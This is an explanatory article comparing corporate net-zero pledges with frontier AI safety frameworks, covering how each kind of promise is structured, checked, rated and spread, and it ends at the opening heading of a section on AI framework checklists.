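# Corporate net-zero pledges as a precedent for AI safety frameworks

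## What net-zero pledges and AI safety frameworks promise

A corporate net-zero pledge is a company's public promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to a low level by a set year, often 2050, and to balance the rest by removing the same amount from the atmosphere. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a test shows danger. Both began as voluntary promises, and companies largely write their own.

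Corporate net-zero pledges came before AI safety frameworks and are far more numerous. Investors, researchers and campaigners have had years to build tools for telling strong pledges from weak ones, and much the same problem now arises with AI frameworks. No systematic study seems to have compared the two, so the parallel is mostly inferred from what is known about each.

### Why net zero, and whose emissions

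Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so each year's emissions add to those of earlier years, and the peak temperature depends on the running total. Warming from carbon dioxide therefore stops only when people put no more of it into the air than they take out. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world must reach this point in the early 2050s to have a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, with all greenhouse gases together reaching net zero about two decades later. People often confuse these two dates. *Zeroing In On Net-Zero*, a law review article on corporate pledges by Esty and de Arriba-Sellier, gives 2050 as the deadline for greenhouse gases as a whole. A company that pledges net zero for every gas by 2050 is therefore nominally ahead of the global schedule, though whether it actually is depends on what it counts.

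A company has to decide which emissions count as its own. Most use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that assigns responsibility for emissions using three "scopes". Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, from its furnaces, boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of the product. Several companies can count the same tonne, since a power station's scope 1 emissions are also scope 2 emissions for the factories that buy its electricity, so adding up corporate footprints does not give the world's total emissions.

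Most of an oil company's emissions come from customers who burn its fuel, so the scope of a net-zero pledge largely determines how much carbon it covers. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier give two examples. ExxonMobil announced a net-zero pledge in 2022 that covers only its own operations. In 2021, Chevron's shareholders voted for a resolution asking the company to count some of its customers' emissions in future targets. Both companies could use the term "net zero" for very different amounts of carbon.

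The timing of emissions cuts matters as much as their scope. Suppose two companies each emit 100,000 tonnes a year in 2020 and reach zero in 2050. One cuts in a straight line and emits 1.5 million tonnes along the way. The other changes nothing until 2040, then cuts in a straight line over the last ten years, and emits 2.5 million. Both meet their 2050 pledge, although the second emits two-thirds more. This is the reason for interim targets, which fix an emissions level for a much nearer date, usually 2030 or 2035. Interim targets also fall due while many of the executives who signed the pledge are still at the company, whereas most will have retired by 2050.

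Whether a company has reached net zero depends on how it counts reductions, removals and carbon credits. A reduction means that the company and its value chain emit less than before, for example because a cement kiln burns less coal or delivery vans run on electricity. A removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example in new forest or, after a machine has filtered it out, underground. A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne that somebody else has removed or avoided emitting, perhaps by leaving a forest standing. A company that buys an avoidance credit still emits its own tonne, which stays in the air. In the strict sense of net zero, a company cuts nearly all of its emissions and uses removals only for the small remainder. Straub and colleagues found that more than a quarter of companies plan to use removals but only 4% have set a separate target for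 them, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the promised fall is a real cut.

### The parts of a safety framework

AI developers give their safety frameworks different titles. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers have since revised several of them, so the details below describe the December 2025 versions, but most share the same basic design.

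An AI safety framework starts with a list of risk domains. The usual ones are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to monitor it. Some developers add large-scale manipulation of people or the loss of human control over a model. Cohere and NVIDIA differ somewhat from the other developers because their lists include discriminatory outputs.

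Within each domain, the developer sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Most thresholds are described in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is a model that could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. xAI used a number instead, and would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. xAI's threshold is much easier to apply and check, but it measures only how a model does on that one set of questions, while OpenAI's is closer to the actual danger.

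Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. These range from written tests to "uplift trials", in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. An evaluation can easily understate what a model can do, for instance if the testers prompt it badly or leave its refusals switched on. METR therefore checks whether frameworks commit to drawing out the model's full abilities, and it found that seven of the twelve do. Nine include commitments on when or how often to test.

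Safeguards come in two main sorts. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who has them can strip out any other protection. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that developers should define the required strength of safeguards as measurably as the risks they address, so that each risk threshold has a matching safeguard threshold. They also want developers to explain in detail why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk tolerable. Without that explanation, a developer can call whatever safeguards it already has "appropriate".

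Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment if safeguards were inadequate, and eight had conditions for halting development. The two are separate because a model can be dangerous before release, if somebody steals it or if it misbehaves inside the company. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, will restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of deployment safeguards, and will pause further development of the model if it cannot reach the required level of security.

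The last part is governance, meaning who runs the process and who can overrule it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. All twelve developers described accountability arrangements of some kind. Stelling and colleagues looked for specific arrangements and found far fewer. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors.

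METR introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, including a February 2026 rewrite that loosened its commitment to pause. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies could change their approach if they explained the changes publicly. Nvidia,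 Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

Of the twelve developers METR lists as having published frameworks, eight are large American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. The other four are smaller or based elsewhere: the American start-up Magic, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea, and G42. The leading Chinese developers are largely missing. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded no published framework for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommended that Mistral, the best-known European developer, publish a full one. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments.

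Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, goes further by requiring publication. It applies to developers that use extraordinary amounts of computing power and, by the California State Assembly's description, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. So some developers must now have a framework, though they still write most of its content.

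### A date and a condition

Here are two invented promises, each in a fairly strong form.

> We will reach net zero by 2050 and emit 42% less by 2030 than we did in 2020.

> If the model reaches threshold X, we will not deploy it until safeguard Y is in place.

The net-zero pledge is a promise to cut emissions by a set amount by a set date. Once the company has said which scopes the pledge covers, anyone with reliable emissions data for 2020 and 2030 can work out whether it met the 2030 target. The cut counts whether the company rebuilt its factories, sold the dirtiest one to a competitor, or had a bad year. A company that tried hard may still miss the target. A miss can also be partial, and a company that cuts emissions by 38% has done most of what it promised for 2030.

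An AI safety framework makes a conditional promise about conduct. If a model reaches X, the developer will not deploy it without Y. The promise has no date, and if no model reaches X, the developer keeps it without doing anything. If a model does reach X, the promise applies at once, perhaps in the weeks before a planned launch, when it is hardest to keep. The developer can get little credit for partly keeping it, since it either deployed the model without Y or did not.

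Checking the second promise also requires different evidence. An outsider needs to know whether the model reached X, whether Y was in place and working, and what the developer then did. The developer controls nearly all of the evidence on each point and, most importantly, controls the testing. Regulators or researchers can often estimate a company's emissions from fuel use or output, but a model's dangerous ability may stay unknown until someone tests for it properly. A developer that tests carelessly may never find that a model has reached X, and will then never appear to break its promise. The clauses on how thoroughly and how often to test are therefore the most important part of a framework, because they apply whatever the model can do.

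Actual documents are less clear-cut than the two invented lines. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier observe that most net-zero pledges lack clear definitions and parameters, so there may be no agreed quantity to check. In AI frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to actions as serious as pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break. Documents can also mix types of promise. A climate pledge can include a promise about conduct, such as closing a coal plant, and the Seoul commitments included one promise with a date, to publish a framework by the summit in France in February 2025. That promise was the easiest for outsiders to check. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had still not published a framework, two of which, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed only days before the deadline.

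### From making a promise to keeping it

News stories and corporate reports often blur the differences between making a pledge, having it validated, having data assured, being rated, and delivering on the pledge. Suppose a cement maker adopts the first hypothetical promise and an AI developer adopts the second.

A company can make a net-zero pledge with a board decision and a press release. This doesn't itself reduce emissions, but it makes the company's stated intentions public. That has some value, since Esty and de Arriba-Sellier expect investors, customers and sometimes courts to hold the company to its words.

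Validation is an outside body's confirmation that the promise, as written, meets a standard. The cement maker might send its target to the Science Based Targets initiative, the best-known validator of corporate climate targets, which would check, among other things, whether the cut is deep enough and covers enough of the value chain. A validator for the AI developer would confirm that the framework has, for example, measurable thresholds and a clear rule for halting. Approval of the text does not show that either company has acted on it.

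Assurance checks whether facts the company has reported are accurate, such as the cement maker's emissions figure for last year. With "limited" assurance, the auditor does a modest amount of work and reports that nothing suggested a serious error. "Reasonable" assurance takes more work and ends in a positive opinion that the figure is right. An accurate figure can still be far too high. An assurer of the AI developer would check whether the developer ran the evaluations it described and whether safeguard Y was switched on. Few such checks are done routinely yet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are no standardised external audits of compliance with frameworks.

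Raters grade and compare companies, usually without asking their permission. Ratings vary considerably in what they measure. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, giving Anthropic the highest mark, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The Future of Life Institute's panel also graded matters such as testing in practice and whistleblower protection, and again gave Anthropic the highest mark, a C+. A good mark from Stelling and colleagues is evidence that a company's promise is more specific, but they caution that it is weak evidence about the company's behaviour.

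Everyone ultimately cares about delivery. For the cement maker, that means emissions are actually 42% lower in 2030, which a company with no pledge, no validator and a poor rating could in principle also achieve. For the AI developer, it means testing honestly every time and holding a model back when the results require it. There are signs that some AI developers are delivering. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, either because a new model triggered an early warning or because they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Outsiders know this mainly because the developers announced it.

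## How net-zero pledges spread

Net-zero targets went from rare to normal among large companies in about five years. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) found that 70 of 1,972 large companies had announced one by 2019, and 1,236 (63%) had by 2024. Governments moved about as fast. *Reframing the climate debate* (Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf, 2022) counts 24 countries that had adopted or were considering a net-zero target at the end of 2018, and almost 150 at the end of 2021. By comparison, the paper notes that women's suffrage took more than 60 years to reach half of the world's countries.

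A practice diffuses when it spreads from one organisation or country to others and earlier adoption affects later adoption. People often use the word more loosely for growth like this, but many companies can adopt the same practice at the same time without influencing each other. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, published a report that helped make mid-century the usual date for net zero. If a thousand boards had read that report and each had set a target without considering what anyone else did, the number of pledges would have risen sharply without diffusion.

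If companies made net-zero pledges because others had, persuading a few prominent companies in another industry to make a similar promise should bring in others. If each company instead reacted separately to the same event, persuading a few would gain only those few.

Hale's *A “Conveyor Belt”?* (2023) lists several ways early adopters could change the choice for later ones. They can show that a strict target is workable and shift what customers, employees and investors regard as normal. A company that already meets a standard in one market can meet it more cheaply in the next, and has a reason to lobby for rules that make its competitors meet it too.

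### The curve and its plateau

The Net Zero Tracker, the research consortium behind Straub and colleagues' stocktake, follows a different set of about 2,000 companies. It counted 417 with a net-zero or similar target in December 2020, 1,144 in 2024 and 1,245 in 2025. Its *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) gives 1,246. The total grew by roughly 200 companies a year between 2020 and 2024, but by only one in the latest year.

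Straub and colleagues attribute part of the 2025 increase, just before the plateau, to better data collection rather than real growth. The consortium had recruited more people and searched more documents in languages other than English. Although the total was flat in 2026, the share of American companies with a target slipped from 52% to 51%, while the share of Chinese companies rose from 23% to 28%.

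Many countries have few companies left without a target. Nearly all large companies in Japan and the UK had one by 2025. Straub and colleagues' figures imply that nearly two-thirds of the companies still without one had their headquarters in the United States or China. Further growth therefore depends heavily on these two countries, and the United States has turned against net zero politically.

Dietz and Hastreiter's series differs from the Tracker's partly because it covers different companies. Their sample comes from the Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor-led project that selects sectors, and then companies, by emissions and market value, so it includes many steelmakers, power companies and oil producers. The Tracker starts from the 2020 Forbes Global 2000 list, which also includes many banks and insurers with small direct emissions.

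The two series also count targets differently. Dietz and Hastreiter add up companies' first announcements by year, so a company that later drops its target stays in the total. The Tracker counts the companies that have a target at each stocktake, so a withdrawal lowers its count. The starting figures, 70 and 417, differ mainly because they are from different dates, and adoption seems to have been rapid in 2020. Both series include "carbon neutral" pledges as well as net-zero targets in the strict sense, and the Tracker accepts nine labels in all, including "climate positive" and "zero carbon".

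Both sets of numbers suggest an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and (in the Tracker's case) a flat top. Diffusion often produces this shape, because each new adopter influences others until few are left to persuade. But companies reacting independently to the same event can produce it too. If a few respond to a scientific report within months, most take two or three years and some take six, the running total of pledges will follow much the same curve even if no company copies another. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence of when and why each company made its pledge.

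### Who moved first

For *The net zero wave*, Green, Hale and Arceo (2024) assembled a dataset covering 2015 to 2023 that records when states and the world's largest listed companies adopted net-zero targets and how robust those targets were. They measured robustness by whether a target followed procedural best practices, such as having an interim target.

Green, Hale and Arceo found that adoption of net-zero targets by both states and companies closely tracked international efforts to mobilise them, especially the UN climate process. Companies in different sectors did not differ significantly in when they set targets or in how robust the targets were. Over time, more companies set interim targets and included scope 3 emissions, but safeguards on the use of carbon credits did not improve in the same way. Among countries, early adopters tended to have more robust targets from the beginning.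 The researchers suggest that later adopters may have acted symbolically, making a commitment without changing their conduct.

They also report that companies, on average, set targets before countries did. The Tracker's own counts make this surprising. In December 2020, 124 of 198 countries (63%) had a target by Straub and colleagues' count, compared with about 21% of companies. Which group came first probably depends on what qualifies as a national target. The Tracker's country total includes targets that governments had only proposed or were discussing. For years, its main evidence for these was membership of the Climate Ambition Alliance, a coalition that countries could join without passing any law. Under a stricter definition, many countries would be recorded as setting their targets later.

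Green, Hale and Arceo describe their method as descriptive, so it can establish that pledges bunched around UN summits but not that the summits caused them. For example, a company's board might decide in March to set a target, and its press office might hold the news until November, when journalists are at the annual climate summit. The pledge would appear in the dataset as a November adoption, although the summit changed only the date of the announcement. Governments and investor groups also often launch initiatives at summits, so a company that announced a target in Glasgow in 2021 might have been responding to the summit, a government or an investor group. To separate these influences, researchers would need to find companies that were exposed to one and not to another.

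In July 2026 the Net Zero Tracker released a historical dataset that could help explain part of how pledges spread. It builds on Green, Hale and Arceo's work, extends it to regions and cities, and covers more than 4,000 governments and companies. Over 700 trained volunteers coded it from public documents. *Beyond the Snapshot* (Frances Green, 2026) describes it as a monthly record from 2015 to the present. Monthly dates would let researchers rule out some explanations, since a company cannot have copied a rival that announced later. They might also show whether announcements cluster after a competitor's pledge or only around summits.

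The first release in the series focuses on the targets themselves, with more indicators of robustness to follow. The consortium warns that when a company seems to have retreated, it has often just revised a definition or reporting method, or an old record has been corrected. The same problem presumably affects some apparent adoptions.

### Five explanations

The pattern across countries partly fits the idea that companies set net-zero targets because their own governments did. The UK put its 2050 target into law in 2019, and almost all of its large companies now have targets. Governments can also give companies a direct commercial reason to set targets. Hale notes that the UK announced in 2021 that bids for large government contracts would depend on alignment with net zero.

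In China and the United States, a national target seems neither necessary nor sufficient for companies to set their own, although it may well help. China's government committed in 2020 to carbon neutrality before 2060, yet six years later only 28% of tracked Chinese companies had a net-zero target. The US government formally abandoned its target in 2025, but the number of American companies with one rose from 279 to 304 in that year's stocktake. Only four of the extra 25 came from newly tracked companies.

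*Are Firms' and Governments' Emission Reduction Commitments Aligned?* (Goodhart, Nieto and Vu, 2026) analyzes more than 89,000 firm-level observations from 94 countries. Companies were more likely to monitor their carbon dioxide emissions and manage their energy use if their country had a net-zero target for 2050 or earlier. This suggests that national targets influence what companies do. However, companies can monitor emissions without making a net-zero pledge, and countries with these targets may have other policies that explain the link.

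Investors organised in the same years that companies were setting targets. *Behind Schedule*, an article on corporate climate commitments, lists the main initiatives: a task force on climate-related disclosure in 2015, Climate Action 100+ in 2017, an alliance of asset owners in 2019, another of asset managers in 2020, and finally the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero. This timing is consistent with investors having helped spread the pledges, but many other developments coincided with the pledges too.

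Straub and colleagues found that 44 of 100 very large private companies had net-zero targets in 2025, compared with 63% of the listed ones. Investor pressure could explain this gap, since private companies don't face votes by public shareholders. But private companies also tend to face weaker disclosure rules, and the two groups may differ in country and industry.

Dietz and Hastreiter examined which company characteristics predicted the announcement of a target the following year. Companies with higher total emissions than others in their sector were more likely to announce one, as one would expect if investors were concentrating on the biggest emitters. But market value made no clear difference, even though investors might be expected to press hardest where they have the most money at stake.

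Of the explanations for how pledges spread, campaigns that recruit signatories have the best direct evidence. The largest is Race to Zero, a UN campaign that asks companies, cities and other bodies to commit to net zero and meet minimum criteria. Political scientists call this "orchestration", in which a public body steers others towards its goals by persuasion rather than command. Green, Hale and Arceo found that adoption tracked international mobilisation, which is what we would expect if the campaigns worked, subject to the caveats about timing above. Hale discloses that he has been involved in several of these efforts. This does not undermine the finding, but it would be good for researchers with less connection to the campaigns to confirm it.

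Campaigns can also make a practice look more widespread than it is, because a count of signatories can include governments with no evident plans to set their own targets. Four Brazilian states (Acre, Amapá, Rondônia and Tocantins) signed a memorandum committing them to pursue net zero as soon as possible. Straub and colleagues looked for evidence that these states intended to adopt their own targets and found none.

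Imitation of peers is perhaps the most intuitive explanation, but it is hard to test. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) looked for signs of it in one recent report from each of 828 companies listed in the United States. The researchers used keywords to find the paragraphs about climate. Four language models trained to classify climate text then labelled each paragraph by its tone, how specific it was, and whether it contained a commitment or mentioned a target. A report counted as "specific", for example, if more than 40% of its climate paragraphs were. The resulting profiles were very similar across industries and company sizes, which Hassani and colleagues interpret as widespread mimicry. Net-zero pledges also often had little connection with the tone of the text around them.

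Similar reports are consistent with copying but do not demonstrate it. With one report per company, nobody can tell who wrote a phrase first. The companies also face the same American rules, and many use the same reporting frameworks, which would make their reports alike even if no company had read another's. The labels are also fairly coarse, with a report with 41% specific paragraphs and one with 95% both counting as specific, which makes reports look more alike than they are.

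Other findings make it less clear that companies were imitating each other. Green, Hale and Arceo found no significant difference in timing between sectors, though some industries should have adopted pledges earlier than others if companies mainly copied their direct competitors. Companies may instead have copied well-known leaders in any industry. Internal readiness also mattered. Dietz and Hastreiter scored companies on 13 climate management practices, such as giving a board member responsibility for climate or setting an internal carbon price. Within a sector, companies were 2.7 percentage points more likely to announce a target the next year for each additional practice they had. The companies that made pledges had often already started preparing, so they seem to have considered the decision rather than simply followed others.

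The last explanation is the phrase "net zero" itself. According to Van Coppenolle and colleagues, diplomats and campaigners had earlier tried other goals, including percentage cuts in emissions, a maximum concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and a 2°C limit on warming. A company cannot do much with a limit on global temperature. The IPCC's 2014 assessment established the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit for a given level of warming, which made it possible to turn a temperature limit into a net-zero target. Advocates then promoted the idea, among them the "Lionesses", an informal network of mostly female climate negotiators and campaigners founded in 2013.

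Zero is an unusually convenient target. It is the same for everyone, so a company can adopt it without first arguing about its fair share, and journalists and customers can ask about it in a single question. But this convenience cannot explain when pledges spread. The Paris Agreement of 2015 already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, yet four years later only 70 of Dietz and Hastreiter's companies had a target. The IPCC's 2018 report added a much nearer date, which Van Coppenolle and colleagues regard as the tipping point for countries. The term "net zero" probably made each of the other mechanisms more effective, because investors and campaigners could all ask for the same thing. Companies could also use it for very different promises. In 2026 only 11% of companies with targets met all of the Net Zero Tracker's minimum criteria.

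### AI developers as a small, convened group

Only about a dozen companies have published AI safety frameworks, too few to learn much from an adoption curve about how the practice spread. The closest parallel is with the campaigns that recruit signatories. METR and Anthropic were working on frameworks before the Seoul summit, but governments got a group of companies to commit to publishing them together. Hale argues that orchestration works when the convenor has legitimacy and some leverage over those it convenes, and governments that might later regulate AI had at least some of both. The Seoul signatories that missed their deadline to publish are the counterparts of the Brazilian states.

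Imitation is also plausible among AI developers, perhaps more so than for net zero. A dozen developers compete for the same staff and customers and can easily read each other's policies, which mostly look alike. But as with Hassani and colleagues' climate reports, the similarity doesn't establish imitation. METR's proposal and the Seoul text gave every developer a common template, so the frameworks could look alike without any copying between developers. Interviews with the people who wrote the frameworks, or dated drafts, would be better evidence than the similarity of the final documents.

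The remaining explanations seem weaker for AI. California's law took effect only after all twelve developers in METR's comparison had published frameworks, although the prospect of regulation may have influenced some of them earlier. No investor coalition on the scale of the climate alliances appears to have demanded frameworks. AI developers also have no equivalent of "net zero", a single number that companies can be asked about. A common slogan might bring in more companies, but the climate record suggests that it would increase the number of frameworks more than it would improve their quality.

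## Integrity criteria for judging a pledge

Integrity criteria are checklists of features that a pledge must have to count as credible. Researchers and campaigners developed them because outsiders can learn so little from the words "net zero" about what a company will do. Anyone can apply them using a company's public documents, even without the company's cooperation.

Some criteria are procedural and concern how a company manages its pledge, such as whether it has a plan, an interim target and annual progress reports. Others are substantive and concern what the pledge would achieve, such as whether the cuts are deep enough and cover enough of the company's emissions. Procedural criteria are much easier to check, since a researcher can find out in an afternoon whether a company has published a plan. Deciding whether its cuts are deep enough requires a view on how quickly the industry can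 change and how much of the remaining carbon budget it should get, and reasonable people disagree about both.

### From the starting line to seven criteria

Race to Zero, the UN campaign that recruits companies and cities, called its minimum criteria the "starting line". The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford gives three examples: a published plan, immediate measures to cut emissions, and annual reporting. In June 2022, 246 of the 702 corporate targets in the Net Zero Tracker's database (35%) met these minimum criteria. *Net Zero Stocktake 2022* (Hans, Kuramochi et al., 2022) called the starting line "necessary but by no means sufficient". The report did not assess whether targets were adequate, or even whether a company's interim target was compatible with its net-zero date.

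The UN was by then working on something more demanding. In March 2022, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Expert Group, chaired by former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, to stop false and ambiguous claims from undermining net zero. The group held 40 consultations in seven months and published *Integrity Matters*, which made ten recommendations, at that November's climate summit in Egypt. Its follow-up review, also titled *Integrity Matters* (2024), restates them.

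Under the substantive recommendations, companies should set targets for total emissions across their value chains, including interim targets for 2025, 2030 and 2035. The targets should be at least consistent with scenarios in which global emissions fall by half or more between 2020 and 2030. Companies should also publish a plan that covers matters such as investment and executive incentives, move away from fossil fuels, and bring their lobbying into line with their pledge.

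The Net Zero Tracker's current checklist draws on the starting line, the expert group's report and guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization. The version that Straub and colleagues charted for companies in 2025 has seven criteria:

1. The company has formally adopted the target, and not merely proposed it.
2. The net-zero year is 2050 or earlier.
3. The company has an interim target for reducing emissions.
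4. It has published a plan for meeting both the interim and the long-term target.
5. It publishes annual progress reports on its actions and their outcomes.
6. It clearly defines its use of carbon credits, including any conditions.
7. The target covers all greenhouse gases.

For fairness, Straub and colleagues waive the 2050 deadline for companies outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A Chinese company aiming for 2060 can therefore still pass.

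The text of their report also lists an eighth criterion, that the target covers scopes 1, 2 and 3. The chart for companies omits it and has a bar labelled "all seven criteria", and the 2026 edition also refers to seven. Scope coverage therefore doesn't seem to count towards the headline pass rate, although it may matter more than all the other criteria for an oil company or a carmaker.

None of the criteria concerns the depth of the cuts, so a 1% interim target satisfies criterion 3 as well as a 50% one. The list has no equivalent to the expert group's benchmark of halving emissions by 2030.

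### Where pledges fail

In 2025, 90 of 1,245 companies with targets (7%) met all seven criteria, and in 2026, 11% did. The pass rate was higher in 2022, at 35%, because the test was easier. The Net Zero Tracker still describes companies that pass as being at the "Starting Line", but the 2022 test was mostly procedural, and the newer one also covers matters such as greenhouse gases and carbon credits.

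Most large companies now do fairly well on the procedural criteria. In 2022, Hans and colleagues found that only about half of companies with net-zero targets had any interim target. By 2025, Straub and colleagues counted interim targets among companies' relative strengths, along with formal adoption, plans and annual reports. Reporting is the least impressive of these strengths, since large listed companies usually publish an annual sustainability report anyway.

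Companies do worse on substance. Many targets cover only carbon dioxide, not other gases such as methane. Almost a third of the companies in the database let themselves count carbon credits towards their targets, and 60% of those set no conditions, such as a maximum share. The UN High-Level Expert Group also concluded in 2024 that the main gaps were substantive.

Scope 3 is another common gap, whether or not it counts towards the score. Sustainability Online's *64% of the world's largest companies have net-zero targets* (2026) reports that 93% of company targets cover scopes 1 and 2, but only 48% fully cover scope 3 and another 24% cover part of it. A lack of data on suppliers and customers, which companies often cite, can't be the whole explanation. *Emission Impossible*, a report from the business research group the Conference Board, found that 82% of S&P 500 companies disclosed scope 3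 emissions, but only 33% had an explicit target for reducing them.

The headline pass rate is also low because a company has to meet all seven criteria. If 73% of companies met each criterion, and meeting one made a company no more likely to meet another, 11% would meet all seven (0.73⁷). At 68% per criterion, 7% would. A modest improvement on each criterion can therefore produce a large proportional rise in the headline rate. In reality the criteria are surely correlated, because a company that takes its plan seriously is likely to take its reporting seriously too. This makes it more likely that one or two hard criteria are keeping the pass rate down.

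Longer checklists usually have even lower pass rates. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, uses 21 indicators to judge transition plans. According to the expert group's review, only 2% of the companies that reported having a plan in 2023 disclosed information on all 21.

### Are the pledges getting better?

The number of companies meeting all seven criteria has risen quickly from a low base. The Net Zero Tracker counted 45 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In 2026, 11% of the 1,246 companies with targets met all seven, or about 137. The share of targets with a published plan also rose over the latest year, from 69% to 78%. The simplest explanation is that companies improved their pledges, but the figures could also have risen because the Tracker followed different companies, applied different criteria or searched more thoroughly.

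Changes in the sample can explain very little of the latest rise in the number of companies meeting all seven criteria. The Net Zero Tracker reports that 92% of the governments and companies it follows kept the same or a similar target status between 2025 and 2026. If companies changed at about the overall rate, roughly 100 of those with targets in 2026 might be new to the sample. About half of them would have to meet all seven criteria to account for the increase of 47, but only about one in nine companies does so overall.

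A change in the criteria would matter much more. Suppose the 2025 figure included the eighth criterion, on scopes, and the 2026 figure did not. About 48% of targets fully cover scope 3, and the share is probably higher among companies that meet the other seven criteria, perhaps 65%. Applying the eighth criterion in 2026 would then reduce the pass rate from 11% to about 7%, erasing the whole improvement. The Tracker probably used the same test in both years, because the 2025 chart has an "all seven" label, but it would be good for the Tracker to confirm this.

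Better searching is the hardest explanation to rule out. A company that meets six criteria but whose plan exists only in Korean would pass once a volunteer found the plan. Straub and colleagues acknowledge that extra volunteers and wider language coverage contributed to the 2025 growth in targets, and these would also have helped find plans and progress reports.

The Tracker's records on 100 large private companies suggest how big this effect could be. In April 2024, they showed published plans for 20% of the companies with targets. By September 2025, the share was 59%. The Tracker began updating these records regularly in the same period. New plans must account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

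Pledges probably improved somewhat in 2026, since about 110 more companies had plans than the year before. Researchers could check by finding, for each company that newly met all seven criteria, the date of the document that qualified it. If the plan was published in 2023, the change would suggest better searching rather than a better pledge, while a plan published in 2026 would suggest that the pledge itself had improved. Even a better pledge may not be voluntary, since some companies were preparing for disclosure laws that require a transition plan.

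### A weak pledge that passes

Suppose an invented tile maker, Harrow Ceramics, emitted 500,000 tonnes in 2020 from its kilns and the electricity it bought, while its suppliers and customers emitted another 500,000 tonnes. Its annual report contains this pledge:

> Our operations will reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, with a 5% cut from 2020 levels by 2030. We may use high-quality carbon credits.

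Harrow's board has formally adopted the target, and the company publishes a plan and an annual progress report. It meets the criteria on adoption, date, interim target, plan and reporting. It fails on greenhouse gases, because the pledge covers only carbon dioxide. It also fails on carbon credits, because "may" and "high-quality" don't set clear conditions. Harrow scores five out of seven, and real companies often fail the same two criteria.

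Somebody in the communications department then rewrites the pledge:

> Our operations will reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, with a 5% cut from 2020 levels by 2030. We will use only certified carbon credits, up to 60% of our 2020 emissions.

Harrow's pledge now meets all seven criteria, although nothing in its factories has changed. Nearly all of a tile kiln's emissions are carbon dioxide, so including other greenhouse gases adds very little to the emissions covered. The rule on credits has a quality condition and a cap.

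The new pledge is still very weak. It requires Harrow to cut 25,000 tonnes a year by 2030, which is 2.5% of the million tonnes from its whole value chain. In 2050 its operations could emit 300,000 tonnes a year if it bought credits for all of them. The pledge doesn't cover emissions from Harrow's suppliers and customers. The eighth criterion would have caught only the last of these problems.

Harrow might not have to cut the 25,000 tonnes, because it could report a 5% cut by changing how it calculates its emissions. *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), from the research institute IIASA, reports that accounting flexibility alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by a factor of about two. The research article that IIASA describes proposes a net-zero blueprint for each industry to limit this flexibility.

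Real companies also set interim targets that meet the criterion but are too small. Trellis, a news site on sustainable business, reports that 51 of the world's largest companies, analyzed in 2024, planned a median emissions cut of about 30% by 2030 across their value chains, when a 1.5°C limit required at least 43%. The seven criteria also have no test for "frontloaded" action, which Becker et al. (2026) include in their definition of a good net-zero strategy.

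The Tracker could add a criterion on the depth of cuts, but it would have to choose a number. The 2024 analysis used 43% as its benchmark, and the UN expert group used at least 50%. A single figure would also be easy for a software company to meet and perhaps impossible for a cement maker. Separate figures for each industry would be a better test, but assessing a company would take more expertise and time.

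### A checklist for AI safety frameworks

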